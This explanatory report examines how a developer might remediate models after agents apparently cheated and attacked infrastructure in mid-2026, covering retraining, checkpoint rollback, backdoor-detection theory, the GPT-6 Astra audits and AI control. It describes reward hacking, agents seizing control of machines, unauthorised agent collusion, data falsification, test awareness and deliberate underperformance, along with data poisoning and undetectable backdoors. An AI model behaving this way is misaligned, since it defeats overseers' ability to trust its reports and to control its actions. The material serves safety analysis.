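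The falsified transcripts from July 2026 came from evaluations, which measure a model without adjusting its weights. The transcripts could change a model only if a developer later trained it on them. Any damage to the weights came from training runs in the preceding months.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past attempts at training and evaluation tasks. It paid particular attention to the training runs behind the internal research model it calls IM1, which did most of the damage in July.

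Cheating rose over those runs. Most of it was looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code. In a more serious case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It got into where the original was stored and copied it. It briefly questioned in its reasoning whether this was allowed, then went ahead and received a high reward.

Agents also increasingly probed the systems around them, especially when they lacked a tool or internet connection they needed. One agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time and earned a reward.

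Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at roughly the same rate overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply during one run. OpenAI believes this began as a side effect of training models to work together through an official collaboration tool. Agents learned that cooperation was rewarded, and some then cooperated without permission.

OpenAI says only that this reinforcement may have contributed to what IM1 did in July. IM1 was also trained for persistence, and agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned. OpenAI had improved its search using what it knew about the July incident, so the search is probably best at finding similar misconduct. No outsider has confirmed the findings, because the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues excluded the earlier training incidents. Still, a rise within a single run is fairly good evidence, and such a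 rise is expected when a scorer rewards cheating.

### Retraining from clean data

Advocates of rebuilding would discard the weights and train a new model with data and scorers the developer has checked. This removes everything the old model learned, including habits nobody has discovered.

It works only if the developer also fixes what went wrong. The same impossible tasks and the same scorer would probably produce another model that cheats, just as OpenAI's rebuilt package server still had flaws that agents could exploit. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but finds it difficult to ensure that every problem in a large training run can be solved as intended. It is therefore extending its use of scorers that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An honest agent can then earn some reward on an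 impossible task, where previously training reinforced only cheating that the scorer accepted.

Clean data is hard to guarantee. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic staff in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If a collection of a billion documents contained 250 such documents and reviewers read a million chosen at random, they would have about a 78% chance of missing all 250. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories in 2025 and so gave users a way around the safety training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

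A new model can also learn bad behavior from an older one. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, a practice called distillation when one model serves as the teacher. If the teacher learned to cheat, its solutions may contain cheats that the new model could imitate. OpenAI now plans to filter such synthetic data more strictly and to run alignment tests on internal models that serve as teachers, even if it never releases them.

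Developers often don't need to retrain a model from scratch. They first train it on a large body of text and then apply reinforcement learning. If the text was clean, they can keep the model from the first stage and repeat only the later training.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Going back to one corresponds to repairing a system, since the developer keeps whatever the evidence doesn't implicate. Like a backup, the checkpoint must predate the tampering. OpenAI's timeline gives several possible dates, all in 2026.

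| Checkpoint saved just before | What agents did on that date | What the model might already have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | To leave messages for other agents |
| 12 May | Posted the first message asking other agents for a file | To attack the package server when a task is blocked |
| 8 May | Tried to break into the package server during a blocked spreadsheet task | To write files to a shared server |
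| 20 April | Wrote the first known file of their own to the package server | To cheat in ways that never involved the server |

The narrative in OpenAI's report starts with the 8 May event. The 20 April file appears only in the list of key events at the end, so a developer who relied on the narrative would choose a date 18 days too late.

An even bigger problem is that these dates show when agents misused one server, not when a particular model learned to do so. OpenAI began the training runs for its new research models in May and June, so the file from 20 April may well have come from another model. If IM1 started from weights that had already been through reinforcement learning, it could have inherited habits from before April. An agent that earned a reward by copying an answer from a website would have left no trace on the package server.

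A checkpoint from before 20 April would also predate the new training runs. Going back that far would mean repeating all of IM1's later training, so it would save little compared with retraining.

The developer could instead test the checkpoints themselves, by giving each one the same impossible tasks and finding where cheating starts to increase. This dates the behaviour directly, but a habit develops gradually and has no exact starting point, unlike a file that an intruder left in a backup. Rare cheating is also easy to miss. If a checkpoint cheats in 0.2% of attempts, the chance that 500 tests reveal no cheating is 0.998^500, or about 37%, and the developer would need about 1,500 tests to bring that below 5%. The developer also has to decide how much cheating is acceptable, because early checkpoints may cheat a little too.

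### Limits on detecting backdoors

The remaining option is to keep the model and test it, which is closest to the position of those who trust only what they can measure. But good behaviour has no reference value to compare the results against. Testers can look for particular kinds of misconduct, but a model may misbehave only in circumstances they never try.

Testing can fail entirely to reveal a deliberately planted backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits. Checking the model's accuracy on ordinary applications won't reveal the backdoor to the bank.

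"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This kind of backdoor can also survive further training. The second result covers certain simple networks, where a tester can examine all the weights and the training data and still find nothing. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training.

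Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the second result to deeper networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. That layer compresses n input numbers into m. The statistical difference between an honest model and a backdoored one is then at most about

√(m/n)

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses a million numbers into 100, the difference is about 1%. A tester with unlimited computing power who had to say whether a model was backdoored would then be right at most about 50.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

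Large language models are built differently from these networks. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a method that extends undetectable backdoors to some language models, but they consider it far from practical. The proofs all assume that a trainer plants the backdoor on purpose. Nobody designed IM1's habits to be hidden, and OpenAI found them by reading what its agents had written. The proofs matter more if an intruder, human or AI, has controlled the training computers, because the developer then can't conclude from a clean test that there is no backdoor.

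Backdoors planted through data alone are easier to deal with. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only supply labelled examples, some containing a trigger that sets off bad behaviour. The paper proves that if training can learn the trigger from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

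False rewards from a deceived scorer resemble poisoned labels more than tampered random numbers, so this result is mildly encouraging for a developer in OpenAI's position. But Kaneko assumes the examples come from a fixed source, whereas reinforcement learning agents produce their own. The defender also needs examples of the trigger activating the backdoor, which someone must first find. The proof does not cover how to detect that a model has a backdoor.

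### The audits of GPT-6 Astra

The most detailed recent audit results are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a decoy system during very hard ExploitGym tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
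| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused harm such as an unauthorised purchase or data leak in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious misconduct flag on 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI ran most of these tests without the safeguards that protect its products, and deliberately made many of them difficult. Astra did better on all the tests. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the largest improvements were on tests that resemble the July incident. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had corrected specific faults but left a more general tendency in place. OpenAI answers that it built no training tasks to match the decoy test, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

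An outside test gives the critic some support. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra has therefore learned to respect stated limits much better than implied ones. No real systems were at risk, and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which makes the result harder to interpret.

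Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. (The LessWrong post misstates Sol's rate as 0.36%.) But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

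That caution is reasonable, but awareness in half the samples could not by itself hide a large problem. Suppose Astra behaved well only in the tests it recognised, and always said in its reasoning when it recognised one. It would still behave normally in the other half, so the measured rate of misconduct would be half the true rate. To make a true rate of 20% look like 1%, Astra would have to recognise 95% of the tests, which would mean it often recognised a test without saying so in its reasoning.

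Astra is better placed to hide misconduct than earlier models. When OpenAI told models to control the form or content of their reasoning, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%, for reasoning of similar length. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test deliberately, it could do so without being caught. OpenAI found the July misconduct largely by reading agents' reasoning, so the same search might miss more in a model like Astra.

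Even a perfect score leaves some risk. A failure rate of 0.3% could go unnoticed in 1,000 tests and still produce about 60 failures among 20,000 agents, roughly the scale of the July evaluations. OpenAI warns that the absence of attacks on the decoys does not prove that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

### What OpenAI did with the affected models

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of IM1 and models derived from it, rather than trying to clear IM1. It moved the checkpoints of the whole model family to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. In late July, OpenAI said the model had been mothballed, according to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*.

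This was the safest choice, and OpenAI gave up fairly little by making it, because only a small number of staff used IM1 and OpenAI never meant to release it. A company would find it much harder to do the same if its main product were affected. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol in service and relied on the safeguards around it. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that accompany OpenAI's products cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

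OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, but the agents that regained control of OpenAI's package server on 19 July ran on a model that was from the same family as Astra and had different later training. Both statements can be true because OpenAI treats the attack on its own systems as separate from the one on Hugging Face. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks to strengthen its controls and delayed a large reinforcement learning run for future versions until 28 August.

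Being in the same family is weak evidence against Astra if the misconduct came from the later training. Shared reinforcement learning tasks, scorers or data would be stronger evidence. To find every affected model, a developer can adapt the search that CISA prescribed for stolen credentials. The developer lists the models that started from the suspect weights, then the data that any of them wrote or scored, then the models trained on that data, and repeats these steps until nothing new appears. Stopping only the models that inherited the weights would miss a model that learned from IM1's output.

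### Records of training

That search is possible only if the developer has kept good records. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs of the systems used for training, and auditable records of what data went into a model and where that data came from. They consider these defences badly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will get the work funded. They want the US government to publish voluntary security frameworks and to organise exercises in which experts attack developers' systems and try to poison their models.

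For reinforcement learning, a useful record would include each task, attempt, reward and scorer version, and a hash of every checkpoint. After discovering a new cheat, the developer could then look up when training first rewarded it and which checkpoints came earlier. The record has to be in storage that neither the agents nor the training system can change, and it would take up a lot of space.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger defence against their own backdoors, in which the trainer proves mathematically that it followed the agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used, which could come from the customer or from several servers, at least one of them honest. They warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach also suits a company that only supplies computing power better than one that designs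 the training.

A proof of correct training would be valuable if an intruder had interfered with the computation, but it would not have exposed the problem with IM1. As far as OpenAI has reported, its training program worked as designed and reinforced whatever the scorers rewarded. The proof would have confirmed this, and the model would still have learned to cheat.

Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, in which the developer accepts that a model may be compromised and uses monitoring to block harmful actions while it works. OpenAI does this by monitoring all of Astra's tool use. The developer doesn't have to prove that the weights are clean, but then depends on monitors that agents may try to deceive. A model that nobody can clear should therefore have no access to the monitors, their logs or the scorers that will train its successor.
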